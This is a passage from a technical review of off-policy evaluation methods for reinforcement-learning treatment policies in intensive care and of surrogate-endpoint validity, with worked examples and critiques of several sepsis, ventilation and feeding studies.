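$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i G_i, \qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

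Here π_b is the clinicians' policy, G is a patient's return and n is the number of patients. *Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) uses the same formula but divides by the sum of the weights instead of n.

Suppose three patients each receive two treatments. Survival is worth 100 and death 0. Clinicians choose a low or high dose with equal probability, and the new policy chooses the high dose 80% of the time. Each high dose therefore contributes a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each low dose contributes 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

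| Patient | First dose | Condition afterwards | Second dose | Return | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | stable | high | 100 | 2.56 |
| B | high | stable | low | 100 | 0.64 |
| C | low | unstable | low | 0 | 0.16 |

Ordinary importance sampling gives (256 + 64)/3, or about 107, which is impossible because the highest possible return is 100. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives 320/3.36, or about 95. Its estimate always stays within the range of the recorded returns, which makes it much more stable.

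The drawback is that WIS is biased. With only one patient, the weight cancels and WIS equals that patient's return whatever the policy, so on average it gives the value of the clinicians' policy instead. The bias disappears as the number of patients grows, so WIS is *consistent*, but Xu and colleagues are wrong to call it a "standard unbiased estimator". Ordinary importance sampling is unbiased, but only when the clinicians' action probabilities are known and are above zero for every action the policy might take. In hospital data, researchers have to estimate these probabilities too.

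A common warning sign is the *effective sample size*, which Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, report alongside WIS:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all weights are equal. In the example it is 1.6, because patient A has about three quarters of the total weight.

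### Predicting the value with a model

*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) does without weights. It trains a model Q(s,a) of the return that follows action a in state s if the policy makes every later decision. Starting from any guess, it repeatedly refits the model to the targets

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

for all recorded transitions, where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The estimate is the average predicted value at the start of a stay. This resembles ordinary Q-learning, except that the policy stays fixed.

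In the example, with no discounting, both stable patients survived, so the model learns a value of 100 for "stable". The only unstable patient received a low dose and died. The policy would usually give an unstable patient a high dose, but the data contain no such case, so the model has to fill in a value that can't be checked against the data. The policy's estimated value is 80 if the model fills in 0, and 96 if it fills in 100.

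*Doubly robust* estimation starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\hat V(s_{i,0}) + \sum_t \gamma^t w_{i,t}\big(r_{i,t} + \gamma \hat V(s_{i,t+1}) - \hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\Big]$$

The weight w_{i,t} includes only the ratios up to step t, and V̂ is the model's value for a state under the policy. Suppose a crude model predicts 70 everywhere. The two survivors did 30 better than predicted and patient C did 70 worse, so the estimate is 70 + (2.56 × 30 + 0.64 × 30 − 0.16 × 70)/3, about 98. With enough data, the method converges to the right answer if either the value model or the clinicians' probabilities are correct. But it can't correct a guess about something that never happened in the data. Both versions of the FQE model above fit the three patients exactly, so every correction is zero and the doubly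 robust estimate is again 80 or 96.

### How quickly the data run out

Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they recommend a single action in each state. If the clinicians chose a different action even once, the patient's weight is zero. If the policy in the example always chose the high dose, only patient A would count, and WIS would be 100.

Real stays are much longer. The sepsis policy trained on medR's reward agreed with clinicians on both drugs in about 28% of steps among survivors. The stays last up to 72 hours, in one-hour steps. If agreement at each step were independent, the chance of matching a whole stay would be

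$$0.28^{72} \approx 10^{-40}$$

Only about 750 patients were available for testing the policy. If agreement at each decision were independent, even a policy that agreed with clinicians 90% of the time would match only about one full stay in 2,000. In practice, agreement is correlated over time, since a patient who needs no vasopressors at noon probably needs none at one o'clock. Some full matches may therefore occur, but they will tend to come from mildly ill patients for whom both the clinicians and the policy did very little.

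The usual remedy is to *soften* the policy, by letting it follow the clinicians some of the time. Sun and Tang use

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}\{a=a^*\} + \varepsilon\,\pi_b(a\mid s)$$

where a* is the recommended action and ε is 0.1. A disagreement now multiplies the weight by 0.1 instead of 0. If clinicians had a 30% chance of choosing the recommended action, an agreement multiplies it by 0.93/0.3, or 3.1. No patient drops out, but one with a single extra agreement counts 31 times as much as another, so a few patients can still dominate.

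Softening also changes the policy under evaluation. Over 72 steps, the softened policy follows the clinicians' policy about seven times, which brings its value closer to theirs. A larger ε uses more of the data but increases this bias. Sun and Tang also cap each patient's weight at 1.438 to the power of the number of steps, which reduces variance but adds more bias.

### The choice of time step

Sun and Tang measured how much data remains after these precautions. They trained sepsis policies on steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, using 18,377 intensive care stays with a mortality of 5.9%. Survival earned 100 and death 0, without discounting in the evaluation, so a policy's value is simply its estimated survival rate in per cent. The clinicians' value was 94.09. The test set had about 2,750 stays. These are the results for policies trained on one-hour steps, with a separate policy selected for each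 row:

| Step length in the test data | Effective sample size | WIS estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8 | 93.5 to 97.9 |
| 2 hours | 74 | 93.5 | 91.1 to 95.8 |
| 4 hours | 163 | 94.9 | 92.7 to 96.9 |
| 8 hours | 341 | 94.1 | 92.2 to 95.7 |

Longer time steps mean fewer ratios to multiply, so more patients keep a useful weight, but they also record treatment less precisely. When the data come in eight-hour blocks, a one-hour policy sees the patient once per block, and the researchers assume that it repeats its first recommendation for the rest of the block. Whether these policies seem to beat the clinicians therefore depends partly on the choice of step length, which has nothing to do with the reward.

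A worse problem in the validation results is that WIS came close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew. This is expected if 94% of patients survive, because an estimate based on two or three patients will usually be based on survivors. Choosing the policy with the highest WIS can therefore mean choosing the one supported by the least evidence. Sun and Tang guarded against this by requiring a minimum effective sample size, which they set by hand.

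The two kinds of estimator also disagreed. On one-hour test data, WIS ranked the policy trained on four-hour steps first, at 97.6, with an effective sample size of only 26, while FQE ranked it third of four. FQE's intervals were much narrower, but that is little evidence that its estimates are accurate, because some intervals did not contain the estimate itself. For example, the interval for an estimate of 94.38 ran from 94.69 to 94.90.

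### Why values under different rewards are not comparable

Policies trained on different rewards can't be ranked by their OPE values, because each value is in the units of its own reward. Suppose one policy is worth 60 under a reward of ±100 for survival, and another is worth 3 under a reward for falling SOFA scores. Rescaling either reward would change its policy's value but not the treatments it recommends. Tan and colleagues therefore call direct comparisons across rewards "ill-posed", and they did not use OPE to compare CN-PR with its rivals.

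Evaluating the survival and SOFA policies under both rewards does not show which reward is better. If training worked, each policy scores higher than the other under the reward it was trained on, so the choice of reward determines which policy comes out ahead.

This argument is sound, but it only rules out judging policies by the rewards they were trained on. OPE can evaluate any policy under any reward, including one not used in training. It is hard to find a standard that is fair to all the candidates and can be estimated reliably from the records.

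### A common evaluation reward

Xu and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, write an evaluation reward that they did not use for training. They used WIS to estimate every policy's value under that reward. The table gives their results, with 95% intervals in brackets. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

| Policy or training reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
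| Clinicians | −54.50 (−55.5 to −53.5) | −56.94 (−57.3 to −56.6) | −87.61 (−92.5 to −82.8) |
| Survival only | −45.34 (−46.5 to −44.0) | −31.06 (−32.9 to −29.2) | −34.95 (−51.3 to −17.4) |
| Physiology only | −13.12 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −24.97 (−26.5 to −23.6) | −38.97 (−51.8 to −26.1) |
| Survival and physiology | −17.73 (−18.9 to −16.6) | −24.30 (−25.6 to −23.2) | −35.57 (−51.8 to −19.9) |
| Language model scores each step | −17.86 (−18.9 to −17.1) | −20.72 (−22.9 to −18.8) | −38.98 (−52.6 to −25.3) |
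| Simple prompt, GPT-5 | −28.68 (−31.1 to −25.8) | −21.97 (−24.7 to −19.3) | −39.90 (−53.4 to −26.4) |
| Simple prompt, Qwen3-Max | −15.17 (−15.8 to −14.5) | −24.06 (−27.0 to −22.0) | −41.15 (−53.8 to −28.0) |
| medR, GPT-OSS-20B | −12.44 (−13.2 to −11.6) | −18.42 (−20.1 to −16.7) | −39.49 (−52.4 to −26.6) |
| medR, GPT-4 | −12.37 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −18.96 (−20.8 to −17.1) | −34.73 (−52.7 to −16.5) |

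Xu and colleagues summarise this as WIS scores 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% higher than the clinicians'. The sepsis figure is the gain of 42.13 divided by 54.50, so it depends on where the evaluation reward has its zero. Adding 100 to every patient's return would add 100 to every WIS estimate and leave the order of the policies and the gaps between them unchanged, but the percentage gain would become 42.13/45.50, or 93%. Subtracting 100 would make it 27%. The gap of 42 points is more meaningful, but nobody can convert it into lives or days of recovery.

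Policies trained on other rewards also achieve most of this gain. By the same calculation, the physiology reward improves on clinicians by 76% in sepsis, and the survival reward improves on them by 60% in dialysis. medR's lead over these rewards is 0.75 points in sepsis and 0.22 in dialysis. The dialysis intervals for all the trained policies are about 25 to 36 points wide and overlap almost completely, so they cannot be used to rank the rewards. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two policies are equal, especially when both estimates come from the same patients. An interval for the difference between policies would be a better test, but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

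The sepsis intervals are suspiciously narrow. The clinicians' value is an average that weights every test patient equally, and its interval is 2.0 points wide. The interval for medR with GPT-4 is only 1.5 points wide, although its estimate should rest on far fewer patients. The few patients with high weights may have had similar returns, as mildly ill patients with little treatment might. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test patients, so they can't account for kinds of patients missing from the data.

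The effective sample size would help to settle this, but Xu and colleagues do not report it, and they do not mention softening or capping the weights. Sun and Tang did both, and the effective sample size in their one-hour data was still only about 1.7% of the test patients. The same share of 750 patients would be about 13. Xu and colleagues also estimated the clinicians' probabilities with a neural network. Sun and Tang stopped using neural networks for this in their evaluations because the effective sample sizes were too low.

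Better statistics would not show whether the evaluation reward is sound. It is another reward function written by a language model, and Xu and colleagues do not show that it tracks patient outcomes better than the rewards it is used to evaluate. They also do not say what instructions they gave DeepSeek-R1. If the evaluation reward subtracts points for each dose, as medR's does, policies that treat less will tend to score higher. The policies trained on medR did recommend lower doses than those trained on hand-written rewards.

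They treat the survival reward's last place among the trained policies in sepsis and ventilation as evidence against using mortality as a reward. The same doubt applies here, because a policy could save more patients than the others and still score lowest under an evaluation reward based mostly on physiology or doses.

### Evaluating every policy on survival

An alternative is to use the true outcome as the common reward, as Sun and Tang do. Each policy's value is then a survival rate, so policies can be compared even if they were trained on different rewards.

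This standard is fair but provides very little information. An effective sample of 48 patients with 5.9% mortality contains about three deaths. The survival rate then has a standard error of roughly 3.4 percentage points, while the compared policies' estimates are often within one or two points of each other. A plain survival rate also doesn't measure how well the survivors recovered, which CN-PR's reward was meant to capture.

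In a third study, *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate mortality from a richer reward. They trained a policy for tube feeding in intensive care on the records of 11,378 patients. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, plus smaller rewards for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium in range. They estimated each policy's value with a doubly robust method, then converted the values into mortality as Raghu and colleagues had, using a curve of death rates among patients treated by clinicians against predicted returns.

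| Policy | Estimated value | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEN | 9.48 | 18.8% |
| Imitation of clinicians | 8.17 | 22.6% |
| Clinicians | 8.11 | 22.8% |
| Feeding guidelines | 7.52 | 25.2% |
| Random doses | 5.73 | 28.7% |

The clinicians' estimate is close to the actual death rate of 22.5%, but this mainly confirms that the curve fits the patients used to draw it. It doesn't show that a new policy with a higher value would reduce deaths as much as the curve implies. DeepEN's advantage over clinicians is 1.37 points. A fall of four percentage points in mortality would produce most of this, since each life saved is worth 30 points before discounting. Better laboratory values could also produce it, because the researchers scaled those rewards to a typical total of about 3 points. In either case, the curve would convert the gain into a lower estimated death rate.

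The researchers also used estimated mortality to choose the weight on the laboratory rewards, testing six values from 0 to 0.5 and choosing 0.2. This is a small example of ranking rewards by OPE. Expressing the results as estimated mortality allows the six policies to be compared in the same unit, but the choice is only as reliable as the conversion to mortality.

### When rewards are missing

OPE needs a return for every patient it uses, but sometimes the outcome is not in the records. Researchers can drop the unlabelled patients, but this is safe only if, among similar patients, whether an outcome was recorded does not depend on what it was. They can give more weight to labelled patients who resemble the unlabelled ones, but this multiplies the existing weights by a second set and further reduces the effective sample size. If only one patient in ten has a label and the labels are missing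 at random, an effective sample of 48 shrinks to about five. They can also have a model supply the missing rewards, but its mistakes then become part of the evaluation. The medR evaluation uses model-supplied rewards for every step of every stay.

In *Probabilistic Offline Policy Ranking with Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Da, Jenkins and colleagues (2023) rank policies by how closely they imitate experts, without using rewards. They argue that OPE is likely to misrank policies when rewards are sparse or only partly observed. Their method compares a policy's actions with an expert's in the same states, over many random samples of the expert data, to produce a probability distribution for how often the policy acts like the expert. They can then rank policies by the average of this distribution or by its lowest 5%. The lowest 5% may reveal a policy that usually behaves well but sometimes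 fails badly.

The method doesn't require rewards or the clinicians' action probabilities. But it always ranks a perfect copy of the expert first, and it penalises a policy for improving on the expert. If used to test rewards, it would favour those that produce policies close to existing practice.

Xu and colleagues use a similar measure, the share of steps on which a policy agrees with the clinicians who treated surviving patients. In sepsis, agreement was 27.7% for medR with GPT-4, 27.5% for the physiology reward and 25.4% for the survival reward. Limiting the measure to survivors is meant to select good treatment, but many patients survive for other reasons. The gap between medR and the physiology reward is also smaller than the variation between training runs.

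### Regressing outcomes on disagreement

Tan and colleagues evaluated the CN-PR policies by asking whether patients did worse when their clinicians departed from a policy's advice. With each drug's five dose levels numbered from 0 to 4, they averaged the distance between the recommended and actual levels over the T steps of patient i's stay:

$$\bar d_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \sqrt{\big(a^{\text{fluid},\pi}_{i,t} - a^{\text{fluid}}_{i,t}\big)^2 + \big(a^{\text{vaso},\pi}_{i,t} - a^{\text{vaso}}_{i,t}\big)^2}$$

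They converted the distances to standard deviations and fitted a regression for each outcome Y:

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \bar d_i + \boldsymbol\beta^{\top}\mathbf X_i + \epsilon_i$$

The vector X contains age, organ failure at the start, chronic illness, lactate, shock index (heart rate divided by blood pressure) and ventilator use. The model for death is logistic. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the outcome when the clinicians' treatment is one standard deviation further from the policy's advice.

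| Outcome | CN-PR | Survival only | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death (log-odds) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Support-free days | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolves | 7.79 | 5.12 | 5.35 | 6.46 | −4.17 |
| Discharge score | −0.47 | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Fluid dose (mL) | 60.7 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 32.0 | 14.5 |

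For CN-PR, a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement is associated with 62% higher odds of death and 0.84 fewer support-free days. CN-PR matches the best alternatives on death and does better on recovery, and the pattern was similar in the Amsterdam data. This evaluation method has advantages over WIS because it uses every patient, needs no product of ratios, and compares all the policies on outcomes that clinicians understand.

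The random policy was meant as a check, and Tan and colleagues describe its associations as weak or inconsistent. Its coefficient for death is almost zero. But patients came out of shock about four hours sooner for each standard deviation their treatment was further from the random policy's advice. This effect is nearly as large as the survival policy's, which is in the opposite direction. In Amsterdam, patients whose treatment was further from the random policy's advice were also significantly more likely to die, with a coefficient of 0.24.

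The shock result may simply reflect that patients who need little treatment recover sooner. Distance from the random policy partly measures how little treatment a patient received, because a random dose is on average 2 levels away from no treatment but only 1.2 levels away from a middle dose.

The same mechanism can make a bad policy look good. For a policy that never treats anyone, the distance is the dose the clinicians gave. Because sicker patients get higher doses, disagreement with this policy would predict death, long shock and few support-free days. Adjusting for patients' condition at the start removes part of this effect, but not the part due to later deterioration. CN-PR's policy favours minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, so its largest lead, on fluid dose, may come mostly from how distance is calculated, since clinicians who give more fluid move further from a policy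 that recommends little.

The coefficients are also hard to compare, because one standard deviation might be half a dose level for one policy and a full level for another. Tan and colleagues present the results as evidence of "clinical alignment rather than policy optimality". A policy that gives everyone the same low dose would be a useful additional control. If CN-PR did not clearly beat it, the regression would be measuring the amount of treatment more than the quality of the advice.

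### Choosing among policies

Choosing a policy requires only ranking the candidates correctly, or at least placing a good one near the top. An estimator that overrates every policy by 20 points can still rank them correctly.

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in simulation, where they could run each policy to find its actual value. For each task, they trained 256 policies with three algorithms and various settings. They measured the rank correlation between estimated and actual values, and *regret at k*, which is how far the best of the k top-ranked policies falls short of the best policy overall.

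The values the algorithms learned during training were almost always too high. The overestimates were largest for D4PG, which does nothing to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. On the simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies seemed the best but were the worst. Re-estimating the values with FQE reduced the errors considerably, though D4PG's remained the largest. With FQE and algorithms that stay close to the data, Paine and colleagues could rank policies reliably enough to choose one close to the best.

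This is encouraging for OPE, but all the policies for a task had the same known reward. When the rewards differ, some will lead to policies further from clinical practice than others, and FQE is most likely to exaggerate the values of those policies. A comparison of rewards could therefore favour the one whose policy departs most from clinical practice. Using the same training algorithm for every reward, as Tan and colleagues did for CN-PR, prevents differences between algorithms from affecting the comparison, but it doesn't remove this bias.

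The best way to rank policies also depends on how the ranking will be used. In *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) estimate a probability distribution for each policy's value and choose the ranking that does best on average on the user's chosen measure. In their experiments, ranking by a cautious lower bound did not always reduce regret. Suppose three policies have estimated values of 80, 79 and 75, and the third estimate is very uncertain. Someone who can try two of them and keep the better one may do well to include the third, since it could turn out to be far better and can be dropped if it fails. An online shop can work this way, but a failed policy in a hospital could harm patients before it is dropped, so the lower bound may still be the right choice there even when it leads to a worse policy on average.

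## When a measurement can stand in for the true outcome

Deaths are usually too few and too late for researchers to judge a policy on survival alone, so they often use measurements that change sooner, such as organ-failure scores. Drug trials have the same problem. Medical statisticians call a measurement that replaces the true outcome a *surrogate endpoint*, and since the 1980s they have studied how to tell whether one is valid. A valid surrogate has to predict the outcome and also respond to treatment as the outcome does. The correlations that medR and CN-PR use to score rewards do not test the second condition.

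### Prentice's criterion

Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition that Prentice derived from this is

$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S)$$

where Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and W the treatment. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment must not improve our prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and any effect on the surrogate must change the average risk of the outcome.

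Suppose the surrogate is whether a patient's organ function improves within three days. Of the patients who improve, 90% survive, compared with 60% of the others. A new drug raises the share who improve from 50% to 70%. If Prentice's condition holds, survival rises from 75% to 81%. But if the drug also damages the heart, lowering survival by 8 percentage points in both groups, overall survival falls to 0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 52% = 73%. Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases like this, where a treatment improves the surrogate and patients with a better surrogate are more likely to survive, but the treatment lowers overall survival.

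A surrogate can fail even when the treatment has no such side effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) considers an unrecorded factor, such as frailty, that influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Some frail patients improve only because they received the drug. Patients who improved on the drug are therefore frailer on average, and more likely to die, than those who improved without it. Knowing whether a patient received the drug helps predict survival, which violates the condition, and an estimate based on the surrogate will exaggerate the drug's benefit.

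### The CAST trial

The best-known case of the paradox comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, patients who have many premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would prevent deaths. The trial assigned 1,498 patients with at least six premature beats an hour to one of these two drugs or a placebo, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

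In the final count reported by Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The risk of death from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high with the drugs as with placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of a third drug, ethmozine, also ended early because of higher mortality.

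A reward function that gave a point for every hour without premature beats would probably have done well on records from before the trial. Patients with few such beats survived more often, so high returns would have correlated with survival. But training a policy on this function would have rewarded prescribing the drugs. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* mentions a similar case in osteoporosis, where fluoride increased patients' bone density but also the number of fractures.

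### Correlation across patients and across treatments

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two easily confused relationships. *Patient-level* surrogacy means that patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes, which researchers can check in almost any set of records. *Trial-level* surrogacy means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. Checking this requires several randomised trials that measured both. Two examples from breast cancer show how much the two relationships can differ.

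| Surrogate | True outcome | Trials (patients) | Across patients | Across trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer found at surgery after drug treatment | Event-free survival | 12 (11,955) | hazard ratio 0.44 | R² = 0.03 |
| Disease-free survival | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | correlation 0.90 | R² = 0.85 |

R² is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome that is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate. In the first row, patients whose cancer had disappeared by surgery had less than half the rate of later events, such as recurrence, than other patients did. Yet treatment effects on how often cancers disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in treatment effects on those events. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0 to 25%, but even the top of that range is low. The second surrogate, disease-free survival, is much better and could halve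 the time a trial needs. Part of its success follows from its definition, because it counts deaths as well as recurrences.

Buyse and colleagues say that changes in later treatment are arguably the most important reason for such gaps. If doctors see a poor result on the surrogate and treat the patient more aggressively, the patients who did worse at first may catch up. In advanced colorectal cancer, time to disease progression was an almost perfect trial-level surrogate for survival when there were few later treatments, with an R² of 0.98 over ten trials. A more recent analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. In intensive care, clinicians react to the patient's measurements all day, so this problem is probably at least as serious there.

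The correlations between returns and survival described earlier are all at the patient level. Trial-level evidence for a reward function would show that changing treatment in a way that raises the return also raises survival. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* lists three kinds of evidence that the International Conference on Harmonisation, which sets standards for drug trials, looks for in a surrogate: a plausible biological link, an association with the outcome, and trials in which effects on the surrogate correspond to effects on the outcome. A reward that correlates with survival in hospital records has only the second kind of evidence.

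### The surrogate index

A single measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. They use two datasets. One is an experiment that records the treatment and the short-term measurements but ends before the outcome is known. The other is a set of historical records that contains the measurements and the outcome but not the treatment. The surrogate index is the average outcome in the historical records (O) among people with the same surrogates s and the same characteristics before treatment x:

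$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\; X=x,\; O\,]$$

The researchers calculate this prediction for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average prediction minus the control group's. In the organ-function example, the index is 90% for patients who improve and 60% for the others, so the estimated effect is 0.2 × 30, or 6 percentage points.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

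- *Unconfoundedness*: among people with the same characteristics x, who receives the treatment in the experiment is unrelated to how they would have fared. Randomisation ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: Prentice's condition holds among people with the same x.
- *Comparability*: people with the same s and x have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that surrogacy and comparability both require a stable relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes. For surrogacy, the relationship must be the same with and without the treatment, and for comparability, it must be the same in old and new experiments. Neither assumption can be tested without a dataset that contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

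Athey and colleagues use online advertising to illustrate the danger. Suppose researchers learn from informative adverts that people who click are likely to buy. If they assume the same of a clickbait advert, they will overestimate its sales. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website, would probably reduce the error.

They tested the index on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed participants for 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The historical records came from three other Californian sites. The table compares estimates from the index with estimates that assume the average effect so far will continue.

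| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect faded, so the early results were much too optimistic. The index was nearly right after six quarters, but after one quarter it was further from the truth than the simple method. Athey and colleagues knew that six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year results. They propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, which would give users of a new index some basis for trusting it.

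An index can also be the objective for learning a policy, which makes it a kind of reward. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide which customers should receive price discounts. Surrogacy in this case requires that discounts affect long-term retention and revenue only through things the company observes early, such as how much content customers consume.

### What collections of past experiments found

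Online companies run thousands of randomised experiments a year, so they can check short-term predictions far more often than hospitals can. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 200 tests at Netflix with 1,098 test arms. They compared decisions based on an index from 14 days of data with those based on results measured at 63 days. The two agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time.

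That figure is high partly because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right that often. The results for changes worth launching are more informative. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit after 63 days, and none were significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of all the changes with such a benefit. This is good evidence for using the index at Netflix, but the task was fairly easy because the index predicted a 63-day average from the first 14 days of the same measurement. An organ-failure score, by contrast, measures something different from death.

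Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the index on nine long trials in development economics. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, though its standard errors were about half as large as those from the actual long-term outcomes. They found no evidence that the bias depended on how accurately the model predicted outcomes in the historical data. Nine trials are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that predicting well is not enough reason to trust a surrogate.

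In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The experts largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. The exceptions included changes to how a platform treats low-quality content. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years.

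The experts also warned about "metric gaming". Suppose people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification that day, but this would break the relationship that made day-7 activity a useful surrogate. A policy trained to maximise a reward may do something similar, so the low rate of reversals in ordinary product tests is only limited evidence that a surrogate will hold for such a policy.

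Most participants preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from observational records, but most hospitals have only observational records. In a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service, observational estimates of the long-term effects were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with extensive controls.

### Confounding by severity

In hospital records, the most obvious source of such bias is that sicker patients receive more treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients receive either a low or a high dose of a drug:

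| Severity | Patients on low dose | Survived | Patients on high dose | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 720 | 95% | 80 | 97% |
| Severe | 40 | 50% | 160 | 60% |
| All | 760 | 92.6% | 240 | 72.3% |

The high dose is better for both mild and severe patients. It looks much worse overall because two thirds of the patients who received it were severely ill, compared with about 5% of those on the low dose.

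A candidate reward that subtracts a point for every high dose would look moderately good, because its return has a correlation of 0.26 with survival and an AUROC of 0.67. But a policy trained on it would give everyone the low dose. If the survival rates in the table reflect the true effects of the doses, 86.0% of patients would survive under this policy, compared with 87.8% under the clinicians, which is about 18 more deaths per 1,000 patients. If everyone received the high dose, 89.6% would survive.

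Something like this may have happened to Peng and colleagues. One of their sepsis policies looked up the 300 most similar recorded patients and copied the treatment of those who had survived. It recommended no treatment about twice as often as the clinicians did. Peng and colleagues suggest that the untreated patients may have been healthier to begin with and survived for that reason.

### Adjusting for severity

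The standard remedy is *stratification*, or comparing only patients of similar severity. In the example, the correlation between the reward and survival is −0.03 among mild patients and −0.08 among severe ones, so the reward now correctly looks slightly harmful. With many severity groups, researchers can instead use a regression that includes severity. Both methods depend on how well severity was recorded.

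Small errors in that record can undo the correction. Suppose the hospital puts one patient in ten into the wrong severity group, at random. The survival rates then become:

| Recorded severity | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 94.7% | 90.3% |
| Severe | 80.0% | 61.9% |

The high dose again looks worse in both groups. Many low-dose patients in the group recorded as severe were really mild cases, and they raise its low-dose survival rate. A severity score that captures only part of what clinicians notice at the bedside has much the same effect. Buyse and colleagues note that researchers can adjust for known prognostic factors but not unknown ones.

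The timing of the measurement matters too. Researchers can compare patients by severity on admission because treatment has not yet affected it. If they compare patients with the same organ-failure score on day three, they miss any benefit the treatment produced by improving that score. But treatment on day three depends on the patient's condition that day, so ignoring the later scores leaves confounding in place. Weighting patients by their probability of treatment at each step, as importance sampling does, can handle this in principle, but only if the records contain whatever influenced the clinicians' decisions.

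Adjustment, like off-policy evaluation, gives only a guess at the effect of a treatment that no comparable patient received. Even after perfect adjustment for initial severity, a reward could correlate with survival because it tracks which patients are recovering, whatever the reason. It would then be a good measure of prognosis but might not help in choosing treatments.

### Organ-failure scores

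SOFA is one of the few components of sepsis rewards that researchers have tested against mortality across trials. De Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017), in *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*, collected 87 intensive care trials that reported both SOFA and deaths. In the 58 trials that reported SOFA on a fixed day, treatment effects on the score explained only 3% of the variation in effects on mortality. In the 25 that reported the change in SOFA since the start of the trial, treatment effects on that change explained 32%.

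This is a reason to reward improvement in SOFA rather than a low score, though the patient-level evidence would not have suggested that choice. In observational studies, the score on a fixed day predicted death with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.85. In the only study that had tested the change in score, the AUROC was 0.76 on day two and 0.62 on day three.

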